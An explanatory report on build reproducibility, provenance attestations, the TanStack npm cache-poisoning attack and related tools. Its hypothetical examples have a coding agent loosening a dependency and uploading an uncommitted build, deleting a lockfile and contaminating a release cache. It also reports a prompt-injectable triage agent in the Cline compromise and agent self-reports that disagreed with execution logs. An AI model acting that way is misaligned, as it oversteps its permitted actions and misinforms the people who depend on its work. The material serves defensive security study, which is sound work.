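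Nix, a package manager for Linux and macOS, avoids most of this by fixing the inputs in advance. Each package has a recipe that specifies the exact software environment for the build and a digest of the source code. Malka and Engelen (2026) report in *Lila* that over 90% of more than 80,000 Nix packages are reproducible. Age also seems to matter less, since Nanni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which over 99% of Nix packages from 2017 to 2023 still built. The F-Droid sample should have had an advantage because it contained only versions that had passed before, so the difference is probably largely due to how completely Nix records and preserves the environment.

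A company that wants to rebuild its old releases must therefore keep copies of everything that went into them. FreeBSD, another free operating system, keeps copies of its packages' source files. Reproducible Builds' *Volatile inputs can disappear* says that a FreeBSD build downloads from the project's own mirrors if the original site is unreachable. Without such copies, a failed rebuild three years after a release is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the release.

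### When every rebuilder makes the same mistake

A match between two builds is convincing only to the extent that the builds are independent. If one company runs the build server and the only rebuilder, a single intruder or careless administrator could affect both. Levsen, who helps run reproduce.debian.net, asked the audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in one person and encouraged them to set up their own rebuilders. Five or six already existed for Debian.

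A tool called repro-threshold refuses to install a package unless a minimum number of rebuilders have reproduced it. The user chooses the rebuilders and the minimum. According to docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, the user has to trust only that no group of rebuilders large enough to reach the minimum will collude. The tool is still very experimental, and users have to exempt packages that don't reproduce yet. kpcyrd (2025), in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, gives the Linux kernel as an example.

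Independent rebuilders are hard to count because one operator may run several servers. While working on a related tool, kpcyrd considered showing how many parties had reproduced each package, but a list of three server addresses might represent only two parties.

Nix users can share the work of checking builds through Lila. After each build, the user's machine signs a statement that links the digest of the recipe to the digest of the result, and sends it to a central server. If two machines report different results for the same recipe, somebody can investigate. An early version collected more than 150,000 reports. Malka and Engelen acknowledge that the central server is a limitation. The signatures make it hard for the server's operator to forge reports, but the operator can still omit them.

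More rebuilders don't help if they all use the same bad compiler. Debian's procedure more or less guarantees that they will use the same compiler, because the .buildinfo file specifies which version to install. Ken Thompson described the classic form of this attack in a 1984 lecture. A tampered compiler adds a backdoor to certain programs and adds the tampering to any new copy of itself that it compiles. The compiler's source code looks clean, and honest rebuilders who use the tampered compiler would all get the same backdoor.

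The obvious reply is to use a different compiler, but then the bytes will differ even if nobody has tampered with anything. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* notes that output is likely to change even between two versions of one compiler. David A. Wheeler worked out a way around this, called diverse double-compiling:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result has different bytes from the suspect compiler but should behave the way its source code says.
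2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new compiler with the suspect one. If the suspect compiler is an honest product of its own source and its builds are reproducible, the two are identical.

An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in compatible ways to pass this test. Another approach is to build the whole set of tools up from a program small enough to check by hand. Live-bootstrap, which Reproducible Builds (2025) included in its August report, aims to do this. Both methods take a lot of work, but only compiler maintainers need to do it, and everyone who uses their compilers benefits.

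All the rebuilders may also start from the same wrong source, and using more operators or compilers won't fix that. In 2024, an attacker who had become a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, hid a backdoor in its release archives. Part of the code that activated it was in the archives but not in the project's public repository. A distribution that rebuilt xz from one of those archives would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the extra code, but somebody has to do that source check in addition to the rebuild.

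## Rebuilding packages from npm, PyPI and other registries

Debian can rebuild a package because its own servers built the original and recorded how. For registries such as npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages on their own machines or on a hosted service and upload the results, and the registry has no full record of what they did. Anyone checking such a package first has to work out which source version it came from, which tools the maintainer used and which commands ran.

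*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu et al., 2026) distinguishes reproducible builds from verifiable artifacts. An artifact is *verifiable* if an outsider who starts with only the published file can recover enough information to rebuild an equivalent copy.

Suppose the company behind the reporting service publishes it on PyPI. The build may be reproducible, so that the company gets identical bytes every time. But if the public repository has 40 commits from the month of the release, and nothing indicates which one became version 1.4, a branch office doesn't know which commit to rebuild and can't verify the package.

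When Solarin and colleagues built each package twice in their own setup, the two copies had identical bytes for 93% to 100% of packages, depending on the registry, but it was much harder to build a copy that matched the published file.

### Finding the source, rebuilding and comparing

The researchers tested the newest release, as of May 2026, of 34,005 packages from four registries: Crates.io for Rust, npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. Their pipeline uses only information that anyone can get from the registry, the package and the linked repository. It works as follows:

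1. The pipeline looks for the source commit. A provenance attestation names one, and so does a small file inside many Rust packages. Otherwise, the pipeline looks for a tag (a label on a commit) that matches the version number. If there is none, it searches for a commit that mentions the version and dates from between seven days before the upload and two days after it. As a last resort, it takes the latest commit before the upload.
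2. It finds the package's folder in the repository and reads the project's settings to work out which build tools and dependencies to install.
3. It runs the registry's standard build command, such as "npm pack" or "python -m build", with a fixed date.
4. It compares the new package with the published one and records the strictest level at which they match.

There are four levels:

| Level of match | What has to be the same | Example from the reporting service |
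|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | The whole package | Both packages have the same digest |
| Identical contents | Every file inside the package | One package stores its files in a different order, so the digests differ |
| Identical code | Every file that affects how the program runs | A descriptive file in one package names a newer version of the build tool |
| Equivalent behaviour | What the program does | A tool has swapped the order of two functions, but the reports come out the same |

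Solarin and colleagues counted a package as verified if it reached any of the first three levels. They left out equivalent behaviour because no method can reliably decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always do the same thing. The available analyses may be incomplete or wrong, and some packages have none.

### How many packages match their source

Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds verified, depending on the registry. But a rebuild counts as completed only if the pipeline found the source and managed to build a package from it. Counting the failures as well gives a much lower share. These are the results for packages without attestations, which are the great majority on every registry:

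| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that verified | Share of all sampled packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Solarin and colleagues give a range of 25% to 80% for all sampled packages, whether or not they have attestations.

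Even these shares are too high for a registry as a whole, because the sample excluded packages with no link to a public repository. Such packages make up 14.7% to 42.4% of the total, depending on the registry. If nobody can verify them, this method would work for roughly 15% to 25% of all npm packages. A better pipeline could raise that figure, since some packages failed only because they need unusual build commands.

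Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had an attestation for their newest release, so the researchers included extra attested packages in the sample. These verified far more often than the others. On PyPI, for example, the rates were about 75% and 32%.

Most of the advantage of attested packages comes from the kind of project that adopts attestations, rather than from the attestation naming the commit. Such projects probably also tag their releases and use standard build tools. When the researchers ran the pipeline on the same packages without letting it read the attestations, the share that verified fell by only 3.6 percentage points on PyPI, 1.5 on npm and 0.8 on Crates.io, and it rose slightly on RubyGems.

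The commit in an attestation can even be wrong. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes a case involving freezegun, a Python testing library. The release process for version 1.5.2 started from one commit and then made another that updated the version number. The attestation named the first commit, so a rebuilding tool that relied on the attestation produced version 1.5.1.

### Why the rebuilt package differs

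To find out why packages didn't match, two of the researchers on the four-registry study first examined 48 cases by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes each. They then had a coding agent examine 134 more. The agent had to test each suspected cause by correcting it, rebuilding, and checking whether the match improved. It found 185 causes in total, and three of them accounted for 61%:

- In 47 cases, the rebuild used different versions of build tools or dependencies. The maintainer of tidesurf, a Python package, had built it with version 3.2.3 of the code generator Cython. The project didn't pin that version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different code.
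- In 38 cases, the release process had changed the source before building, for example by writing in a new version number.
- In 28 cases, the release process had generated files that the standard build command doesn't produce.

The unpinned build tool is another example of fault B, in a different list of packages. An agent that loosens the version requirement for a build tool could change the released code without editing the program's own source.

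Timestamps caused only 18 of the mismatches, although they are the main cause at Debian. The pipeline avoids many timestamp problems by copying the date from the published package where it can. All 134 packages had attestations, so the causes may be different for packages without them, which are the majority.

A release process can do things that the standard command doesn't, so Solarin and colleagues reran the whole process for 105 packages from Crates.io and 105 from npm. This improved the result for five packages, only one of which became a match. Much of the trouble came from the tool for running these processes locally, because about nine in ten packages that normally rebuilt without difficulty failed to build with it. The one match came from a pinned tool version that the pipeline had previously guessed wrong. A record of the build environment, such as Debian's .buildinfo file, would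 therefore help more than a copy of the commands.

A package's build method mattered much more to whether it verified than its size, age or popularity, which made little difference. Rust packages did well because they are archives of source code, all made with the same standard tool. Packages with parts in a compiled language such as C did badly on npm and PyPI because the result depends on the compiler and its settings. Among Python packages, those built with hatchling often reached identical contents or better, while those built with older setup.py commands rarely verified at all. A maintainer can therefore make a package easier to check by choosing a different build tool and pinning its version.

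### The most popular Python packages

Dietrich and White looked more closely at PyPI. They took up to five recent releases of each of about 2,400 popular packages and removed those with compiled parts, which left 10,449 releases. They tried to rebuild every one with two existing tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild:

| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild produced a package | 7,106 (68.0% of releases) | 5,908 (56.5% of releases) |
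| Identical bytes | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Published code matched the source the tool had chosen | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Equivalent package, given matching source | 3,588 (60.2%) | 4,374 (78.9%) |

Of all 10,449 releases, about 11% were identical with either tool, while 34% were equivalent with Macaron and 42% with OSS Rebuild.

The format of Python packages explains much of the low rate of identical bytes. Each package contains a file called WHEEL, which names the build tool and its version, for example "setuptools (75.6.0)". Another file, RECORD, contains a digest of every other file in the package. If the rebuild uses a newer version of setuptools, WHEEL changes by a few characters even though the program itself is the same. This changes WHEEL's digest in RECORD and the digest of the whole package.

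To recognise such cases, Dietrich and White wrote a tool called daleq4py. It turns each package into a table of facts, such as the tool that built it and the digest of each file. It then applies rules that remove or rewrite facts that don't affect how the program behaves, and compares what remains. One rule removes the name of the build tool if it is on a list of trusted tools. Another ignores RECORD, because daleq4py computes the digests itself. For Python code, the tool compares files after removing comments and formatting. It also records which rules it used, so a reviewer can see why it accepted a package.

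### How OSS Rebuild compares packages

OSS Rebuild, which Google's open-source security team announced in 2025, is a public service that rebuilds published packages. According to *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025), it works out build instructions automatically where it can, and people can write them by hand where it can't. If the rebuilt package matches the published one, OSS Rebuild publishes its own signed attestation, without any work from the maintainer. It publishes the build instructions with the attestation so that anyone can repeat the build.

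Before comparing two packages, OSS Rebuild normalises both by removing differences it treats as harmless. The rules in pkg.go.dev's *stabilize* (2026), part of the project's documentation, sort the files by name, set every date to the same value, clear the owners and permissions, and remove compression. The original packages therefore don't have to be identical byte for byte, although Solarin and colleagues incorrectly say in one place that they do. If two packages still differ after normalisation, developers can add custom rules that replace certain text or leave whole files out of the comparison.

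Normalising helps more when the rules fit the type of package. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java*, a 2025 study, tested OSS Rebuild's rules on 12,283 Java packages that hadn't rebuilt identically. The rules resolved only 9.48% of the mismatches, while a tool with additional rules for the descriptive file in Java packages resolved 24.72%. OSS Rebuild has since added a rule that deletes more than 60 fields from that file, so its figure is probably higher now.

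Solarin and colleagues compared their pipeline with OSS Rebuild on 600 packages from Crates.io, npm and PyPI. Their pipeline verified 331 packages and OSS Rebuild verified 158. The comparison is a little unfair because OSS Rebuild didn't cover half of the packages. Among the 300 it did cover, their pipeline still verified 191 and OSS Rebuild 99. OSS Rebuild did better only on npm, where it verified 46 packages to their pipeline's 39, because its handwritten instructions work better for JavaScript packages whose build transforms the code.

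Oddly, OSS Rebuild verified only a third of the packages it already covers. The researchers ran one version of the tool themselves and acknowledge that they may have missed features that need extra configuration. Even together, the two tools left 39% of the packages unverified.

OSS Rebuild currently rebuilds only the most popular packages on each registry, so a company can't count on it to cover the company's own software. The reporting service, for example, would never be popular enough to be included. But the code for OSS Rebuild is public, so the company could run its own copy.

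### Identical rebuilds in Go

The programming language Go shows that identical rebuilds can work outside an operating system such as Debian. Since version 1.21, released in August 2023, the output of building the Go toolchain (the compiler and the programs that come with it) has depended only on the toolchain's source code. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, explains that the developers removed the influence of the build environment, whereas Debian records that environment. For example, the release date comes from a file in the source, so it no longer matters when somebody runs the build. The developers also build every release on both Linux and Windows and publish it only if the archives are identical.

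*I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (agwa.name, 2025) describes how an outside developer rebuilt all 2,672 Go toolchains released since version 1.21. Every rebuild matched the official release. To guard against a tampered compiler, the developer built the starting toolchain with two different C compilers on two versions of Linux and got the same bytes each time.

Even Go needs some looser comparisons. Apple requires macOS programs to be signed, and outsiders can't reproduce the signature without Google's secret key. The developer therefore used Google's own code to strip the signatures before comparing. The developer at first admitted to having "no clue what it's doing" or whether it could also strip a backdoor, but became confident in the code after studying the format.

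These results cover one program from one team, so they say little about how well thousands of independent maintainers would do. But Go also handles their packages differently. As Valsorda, in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, explains, the Go tool can fetch a package as source code directly from its repository. A public database stores a digest of each version the first time anybody uses it, so that everyone afterwards gets the same source. (OSV's *GO-2026-6179* describes a flaw that let a malicious mirror server get around this check, which the Go developers have since fixed.)

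This system has no separately built package that could differ from its source. If the reporting service were a Go package, its generated tax module would have to be in the repository, and a reviewer could find the zero rate in the diff. The user's own machine would build the package, so a contaminated cache there could still cause fault D for that user.

### What a looser comparison can miss

Requiring identical bytes would produce too many false alarms to investigate. In the PyPI study, 4,777 of OSS Rebuild's 5,908 rebuilds differed from the published package. At half an hour each, checking them would take one person more than a year, and nearly all of the differences would probably have harmless causes. Dietrich and White warn that engineers who get too many such alerts start to ignore them. With daleq4py, about 1,500 packages would still need attention, including those whose source the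 researchers couldn't confirm.

Damage can be in the part that the comparison ignores. Suppose an agent loosens the pandas requirement in its workspace from exactly 2.3.3 to "2.3 or later", then builds and uploads the reporting service without committing the change. Nobody will find fault B by reading the repository, because it still requires the exact version. The loosened requirement is in the published package, in a file called METADATA that lists the other packages the installer needs to fetch.

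A rebuild from the repository produces a different METADATA file, and comparing bytes or contents would reveal the mismatch. But METADATA is on Solarin and colleagues' list of files that don't count as code, so the package could still pass as having identical code, even though METADATA determines which version of pandas runs. The researchers caution that a match at this level doesn't prove that the ignored differences are harmless to security.

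Daleq4py should catch this change, because it compares the requirements after removing only trivial differences, such as the type of quotation marks. OSS Rebuild's standard rules don't alter METADATA either, although a custom rule could exclude it. But the standard rules do clear file permissions, so if the release build left a script without permission to run, the comparison would treat the two packages as equal even though the script would fail on the user's machine.

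Which differences a tool ignores matters more than how many it ignores. Ignoring the order of files in an archive removes many false alarms at almost no risk, while ignoring a list of dependencies removes some at considerable risk. Dietrich and White argue that their rules discard only information that can't affect behaviour, but no program has proved this, so it depends on people having reviewed the rules carefully. A company that relies on such a tool should at least have it list the differences it ignored. Somebody could then check the dependency list separately, which takes much less time than investigating every mismatch.

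A rebuild also has to start from the right source, which for xz meant the public repository, not the release archive. OSS Rebuild doesn't attest to a package that contains code missing from the repository. That rule is sensible, but legitimate release processes also add and change files, as they did in many of the 134 packages that the coding agent examined. A change from one release to the next may be a better clue. In a 2026 talk at the FOSDEM conference, Suozzo described recording which files each build reads and writes, then comparing the records of successive versions. The xz build read test files that it had never read before, even though the tests were switched off. For the reporting service, such a record could show that the release build took its tax module from the shared cache instead of generating it.

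## The TanStack releases: valid provenance on malicious packages

In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 npm packages with provenance attestations that were both valid and accurate. A provenance attestation is the build service's signed record of what it did. Checking one is much easier than rebuilding the package, because a user only has to verify a signature and compare a few values. Rebuilding takes a lot of work, and for most npm packages the result doesn't match the published version.

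### What an attestation contains

Suppose the company behind the reporting service makes its releases on a hosted build service called BuildCo. In the format that SLSA recommends, the attestation for version 1.4 might contain the following:

| Field | Made-up value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | reporting-service 1.4, digest 5f2c… | The artifact that the build produced |
| Builder | BuildCo, hosted machines | The service that ran the build and wrote the record |
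| Build type | BuildCo release, version 1 | How to interpret the parameters |
| External parameters | Repository: company/reporting-service; branch: main | What somebody asked BuildCo to build |
| Resolved dependencies | Source commit 7a3e…; pandas 2.3.3, digest 91bd… | What BuildCo fetched for the build |
| Run details | Build 1042, 9 May, 10:30 to 10:35 | Which run produced the artifact, and when |
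| Signature | Made with BuildCo's key | Evidence that BuildCo wrote the record and nobody has changed it since |

The branch name alone doesn't identify the source, because the main branch may later point to a different commit, so the dependency list includes the exact commit. Even the commit can mislead, as it did with freezegun, whose release process changed the source after the run had started.

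The dependency list may also be incomplete, because even SLSA's highest level requires only a best effort. The format doesn't directly record how a build used its caches, so anyone who trusts the builder also has to trust its handling of caches, which they can't check from the attestation.

An attestation is useful only if somebody checks it. Following the verification guidance in SLSA's *Build*, a branch office would do this:

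1. Verify the signature with a key that the office already trusts for BuildCo.
2. Compute the digest of the downloaded file and compare it with the one in the attestation.
3. Look up how far the office trusts BuildCo's builds.
4. Compare the builder, repository, build type and parameters with the expected values, and reject the package if there is a parameter that the office doesn't recognise.
5. Optionally, check the dependencies in the same way.

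If the office stops after step 3, it knows only that BuildCo made the file from some source. Anyone could copy the reporting service to another repository, add a backdoor, have BuildCo build it, and receive a genuine attestation for the result.

The simplest way to get the expected values is to accept the builder and repository of a package's first version and raise an alert if either changes later. The company could also publish the values itself. In Go, the package name already identifies the repository, so users don't need another source for that value.

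### Three build levels

SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify the record. The current version of the standard, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, also covers how people write and review source code, but the build levels are separate from that. These are the levels as defined in SLSA's *Build* track:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record shows how the package was built, but it may be unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository |
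| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Against changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own commands | Against tampering during the build |

A build that meets none of these requirements is at Level 0.

An attestation has no field for its level. In step 3, the office looks up the builder in its own list of builders and the highest level to which it trusts each one. SLSA's example of such a list includes a builder that claims Level 3 but is trusted by the user only to Level 2. So nobody can tell from a valid signature which level a build reached, which may be why many people got the level wrong in the TanStack case.

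### How malware got genuine attestations

TanStack is a group of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Its releases run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. GitHub gives each release run a temporary token that proves to npm which repository and build instructions the run belongs to, so TanStack doesn't need to store a publishing password.

According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attack on 11 May 2026 went as follows (all times are UTC):

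1. The attackers opened a pull request. A TanStack workflow, a set of automatic build instructions, built the proposed code to measure its size. No maintainer had to approve this, and the workflow shared a cache with TanStack's releases.
2. The proposed code put malicious files among the stored dependencies. At 11:29, the workflow saved them in the cache under the key that the next release would look up. Two minutes later, the attackers removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it.
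3. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started a release. The release restored the contaminated cache, and the attackers' code ran.
4. The code read the temporary token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm. Another merge had started a second release, which did the same six minutes later.

Each of the 42 packages received two malicious versions, 84 in all. Installing any of them ran a program that stole passwords and keys. The program also tried to infect other packages that the victim maintained, and SLSA reports that it spread to more than 170. The attack reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems.

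People carried out this attack deliberately, so it wasn't an AI agent's mistake. The attackers put the name "claude" on the malicious commit, but TanStack notes that they made up the identity and it wasn't Anthropic's Claude.

The attestations correctly listed the builder as a GitHub-hosted machine, the repository as TanStack/router, and the instructions as the release workflow on the main branch. A user who compared these values with the expected ones would have accepted the packages.

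The attestations couldn't show that the release had restored files planted by a stranger's pull request, or that the attackers' code had published the packages instead of the workflow's own publishing step. Reading the release workflow wouldn't have helped either, because the attackers hadn't changed it. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* warns that when a release workflow is badly protected, the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build".

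SLSA's verification guidance assumes an attacker who can start a build and publish to the registry but can't write to the source repository. TanStack's attackers fit this description fairly well, and comparing provenance with expected values is supposed to stop them. The comparison failed here because it depends on separation between builds, which was inadequate.

### Why these weren't Level 3 builds

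According to SLSA's analysis of the attack, the packages' signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from each other. Several reports had wrongly described the attestations as Level 3.

SLSA concludes that a Level 3 service would have stopped this attack route, which Level 3 blocks at several points. A build must not be able to add false entries to a cache that another build uses, or influence the environment of a later build. The build's own commands must also not be able to reach the service's signing secrets.

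That conclusion is true almost by definition, since a service that allowed the attack wouldn't qualify for Level 3. SLSA also has an interest in defending its standard. The distinction still matters because a company can choose a build service that separates its builds and ask for evidence that it does.

To reach Level 3 on GitHub, projects currently have to run their releases through a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. There should be far fewer of these people than developers with their own release workflows, but a mistake by one of them would affect many more packages.

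Level 3 also wouldn't have corrected TanStack's original mistake of automatically running strangers' code with access to the project's resources, because SLSA doesn't cover how projects configure their workflows. Attackers have used the same mistake to steal publishing passwords.

### Two failed runs that published anyway

GitHub marked both release runs as failed. The attackers' code had broken the tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. Yet npm received the first set of packages eight seconds before the first run ended, and the second set six seconds before the second run ended.

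A release published despite failed tests is a clear sign of trouble, but TanStack had no alert for this or any other unexpected release. According to SLSA, the standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run succeeded.

Outside researchers discovered the attack. TanStack says in its summary that they did so within 20 minutes, but its timeline lists the first public report at about 19:50, 30 minutes after the first packages appeared and 24 minutes after the second set. TanStack credits a researcher at the security company StepSecurity in the summary and someone with the username carlini in the timeline. The maintainers responded at about 20:00, and by about 21:00 they had scanned all 295 TanStack packages and confirmed which ones the attackers had changed.

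Removing the packages took longer because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. Nearly all the affected packages had such dependents, so TanStack had to deprecate them and wait for npm's security team. SLSA suggests that an alert on failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since the alert could have led to discovery at most half an hour earlier, and much of the delay came afterwards.

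TanStack admits it was lucky that the attackers broke the tests. Otherwise, the releases might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Comparing each package with its previous release would have been a more dependable check. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), every malicious version contained a new dependency and a 2.3 MB file of deliberately unreadable code. Both would be hard to miss in a list of changed files.

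### An agent's mistakes get an equally accurate record

The route through the cache resembles fault D, where the module with the zero tax rate gets into the release without any attacker. The attestation for that release would list the right builder, repository and commit, as TanStack's did.

The same applies when an agent's mistake is in the source. If a maintainer merges the agent's change and BuildCo builds it, the attestation accurately records how the mistake got into the package.

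An agent's mistake may in one respect be harder to catch than the attack. Security companies scan new npm releases for signs of malware, and TanStack's attackers made detection easier by reusing a published script word for word. Nobody scans the registry for wrong tax rates, so the first person to notice one may be an accountant at a branch office.

Attackers can also turn an agent against the project it works for, as they reportedly did with Cline, a coding agent whose command-line version is an npm package. On 17 February 2026, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), somebody used a compromised publishing token to release a version that also installed an unrelated program, OpenClaw. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms this and adds that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* traces the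 incident to an AI agent that sorted Cline's incoming issues. It cites the security researcher Adnan Khan, who found that the agent was open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. The release still stayed available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads, a StepSecurity figure quoted in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the harm seems to have been small. Attestations could have helped, because a stolen token alone doesn't let an attacker produce one from the expected builder. Cline started publishing with them after the incident, according to Miggo.

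### The four faults with a perfect attestation

Suppose each of the four faults gets into a release of the reporting service, and the branch office finds nothing wrong with the attestation.

With fault A, the dependency list includes only what the build fetched. The build didn't need openpyxl, so the list omits it. The list looks the same whether the program doesn't use a package or the agent forgot to declare it.

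The list may hint at fault B if BuildCo installs the program's packages, for instance to run its tests. The list then records which version of pandas the build used, and a jump from 2.3.3 to 3.0 between two releases would be worth investigating. But if the company made the release before pandas 3 came out, the list shows 2.3.3, even though the branch office's later installation can still select pandas 3.

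With fault C, the list may contain the correct name, version and digest of the vulnerable web library, but nothing in the attestation marks that version as vulnerable. A high build level doesn't help, because SLSA grades each package separately from its dependencies. A Level 3 package can depend on one that has no attestation.

Whether Fault D can reach the release depends on the level. At Level 2, the release build can pick up the module with the zero rate, and the attestation won't record it. A Level 3 service has to prevent the agent's test build from putting false entries in the release build's cache, so the release build should regenerate the module from the correct tax table. This protection works only if the service controls the cache. If the company connects its own shared cache to the build, the agent can still contaminate that cache.

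Attestations are more useful once somebody has discovered a fault. With fault C, the company can search the dependency lists to find every release built with the vulnerable library. Each branch office can then use the digests to check whether it has one of the affected files. With fault D, the contaminated module isn't in any list, but the company can use the dates to find every release built between the agent's test and the day somebody cleared the cache. The first search could miss releases if a dependency list is incomplete, and the second could miss them if nobody knows exactly when the agent ran its test.

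Attestations would also catch the agent that loosens the pandas requirement without committing the change, then uploads the package itself. That package won't have an attestation from BuildCo, so a branch office that requires one will reject it, even though nobody has noticed the loosened requirement.

### Stricter rules for accepting packages

SLSA's first recommendation in response to the TanStack attack is that users require more than a valid signature. They can require a particular builder and repository, evidence that somebody reviewed the source, and a successful run. Requiring the expected builder and repository wouldn't have stopped the malicious packages, since both were correct. Requiring a successful run would have stopped them, although an attacker who took more care with the tests could pass that check too.

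Companies can't reject every package without an attestation, because most packages still don't have one. A more practical policy is to raise an alert when a package that used to have an attestation arrives without one, or when its builder changes.

Even then, few companies have time to check the evidence for every package they use, including indirect dependencies. SLSA proposes that a verifier the company trusts check details such as the builder, the source and known vulnerabilities, then publish the result in a single signed summary. This saves a lot of repeated work, but the company then depends on the verifier's standards.

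TanStack turned off its shared caches and stopped using the trigger that had run strangers' code, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. Turning off the caches would also prevent fault D, but it would make builds slower. The Register's *TanStack weighs invitation-only pull requests after supply chain attack* adds that TanStack now installs new versions of its dependencies only after they have been public for a set period.

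A waiting period works well against malware, which researchers usually find quickly. It would help much less with the mistakes in the reporting service. Fault A doesn't cause an error until the end of the month, and a version with fault D could stay in the registry for a year without anyone outside the company having a reason to examine it.

Another way to detect the tampering is to rebuild the packages independently. A rebuilder with its own cache wouldn't have restored the malicious files, so its packages would have differed from the ones on npm.

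### Builds that the processor signs

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) proposes a way to remove users' need to trust the build service's operators. Kettle is an open-source tool from Arko and Asad's company, Confidential.ai. It runs each build inside a trusted execution environment, here a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Other software on the server, including the operator's, can't read that memory or change it unnoticed.

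A Kettle build works as follows:

1. Kettle requires a lockfile and checks the dependencies against the digests in it. If one doesn't match, the build stops.
2. The server starts a new virtual machine for this build alone. During startup, the processor computes a *measurement*, which is a digest that covers all the software it loads, including Kettle.
3. Kettle runs the build and writes a provenance record in SLSA's format. The record contains the source commit, the dependencies, the build tools and the digest of the finished artifact.
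4. Kettle passes the digest of this record to the processor, which signs it together with the measurement. The signing key stays inside the processor, where the build's commands can't reach it.

To verify the artifact, a user checks that the signature comes from genuine AMD or Intel hardware and that the measurement belongs to a known release of Kettle. The user then compares the digests of the record and the artifact. Anyone can work out the right measurement independently, because Kettle's virtual machine image is reproducible.

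The user doesn't have to rebuild anything, and the build doesn't have to produce identical bytes each time. This helps considerably with registries like npm and PyPI, where many rebuilds fail or differ for harmless reasons.

Kettle would probably have blocked the route that TanStack's attackers took. Altered dependencies wouldn't have matched the lockfile, and the machine wouldn't have contained a signing key to steal. But Kettle doesn't control who can publish to npm, so attackers with a publishing token could still have uploaded packages without a Kettle record. To be protected, users would have had to reject packages without one.

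It would also help with two of the faults in the reporting service. In fault B, the agent deleted the lockfile, so the build would stop until somebody supplied a new one. That would at least draw attention to the change, although the finished package could still accept pandas 3. In fault D, the new virtual machine wouldn't have the contaminated cache, so it would have to regenerate the tax module.

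Kettle would not catch faults A and C. Arko and Asad state that it doesn't detect bugs, malicious source code or bad dependencies. They also exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the server, and they expect researchers to keep finding flaws in the processors' protections. SLSA is nevertheless moving in a similar direction. Its draft rules for build environments would require build services to run on hardware that can measure and attest to the state of the system.

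Kettle also lacks a sandbox between the build and the code that writes the record. Level 3 requires the build's own commands to have no influence over the record. Arko and Asad write that the build never runs alongside the part of Kettle that controls it, but they also describe Kettle writing the record inside the same virtual machine that runs the build, and they list a sandbox as future work. Malicious code in a build might therefore be able to alter the record before Kettle passes its digest to the processor, which would then sign a false account. An earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues, which Arko and Asad cite as a model, already includes such a sandbox.

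## Whether coding assistants check provenance before installing

Agents now often install packages themselves, so they are also responsible for checking the attestation. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) found that agents almost never checked such evidence when nobody told them to.

### Nine copies of six projects

Shan deposited the hypotheses and scoring rules in an archive before running the first trial, and made the deposit public when the paper came out. The experiment used six research software projects, three from supercomputing (faasm, mpi4py and envpool) and three from quantum computing (qutip, covalent and grisp). Shan made nine copies of each project and added *signals*, files that help a user check where software came from, to some of the copies. The signals included signatures, attestations, a software bill of materials (a list of an artifact's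 components) and a channel declaration (a list of the project's official websites and accounts).

In each trial, an agent had to install one copy in a fresh container with no network access. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small model that ran on Shan's own computer. Each model worked in two simple harnesses, one that ran commands directly and one that asked for approval first. A script granted every request, so the experiment tested whether having to ask makes an agent more careful, but not what happens when a person refuses.

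Shan scored the trials from the container's logs of opened files and executed commands. An agent's own account is weaker evidence, because a model can write that it verified a signature without running anything. The two sources often differed. In 998 trials, the agent reported that the software was not installed although it had run an installation command. Many of these reports were probably honest, since most installations failed when the container couldn't download other packages. Shan still used the logs because the question was whether the agent had decided to install, and they record the command even when the installation failed.

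A trial counted as positive if the agent opened a signal before installing, or before the session ended if it never installed anything. Reading the README didn't count.

| Copy of the project | Trials | Agent opened a signal in time |
|---|---|---|
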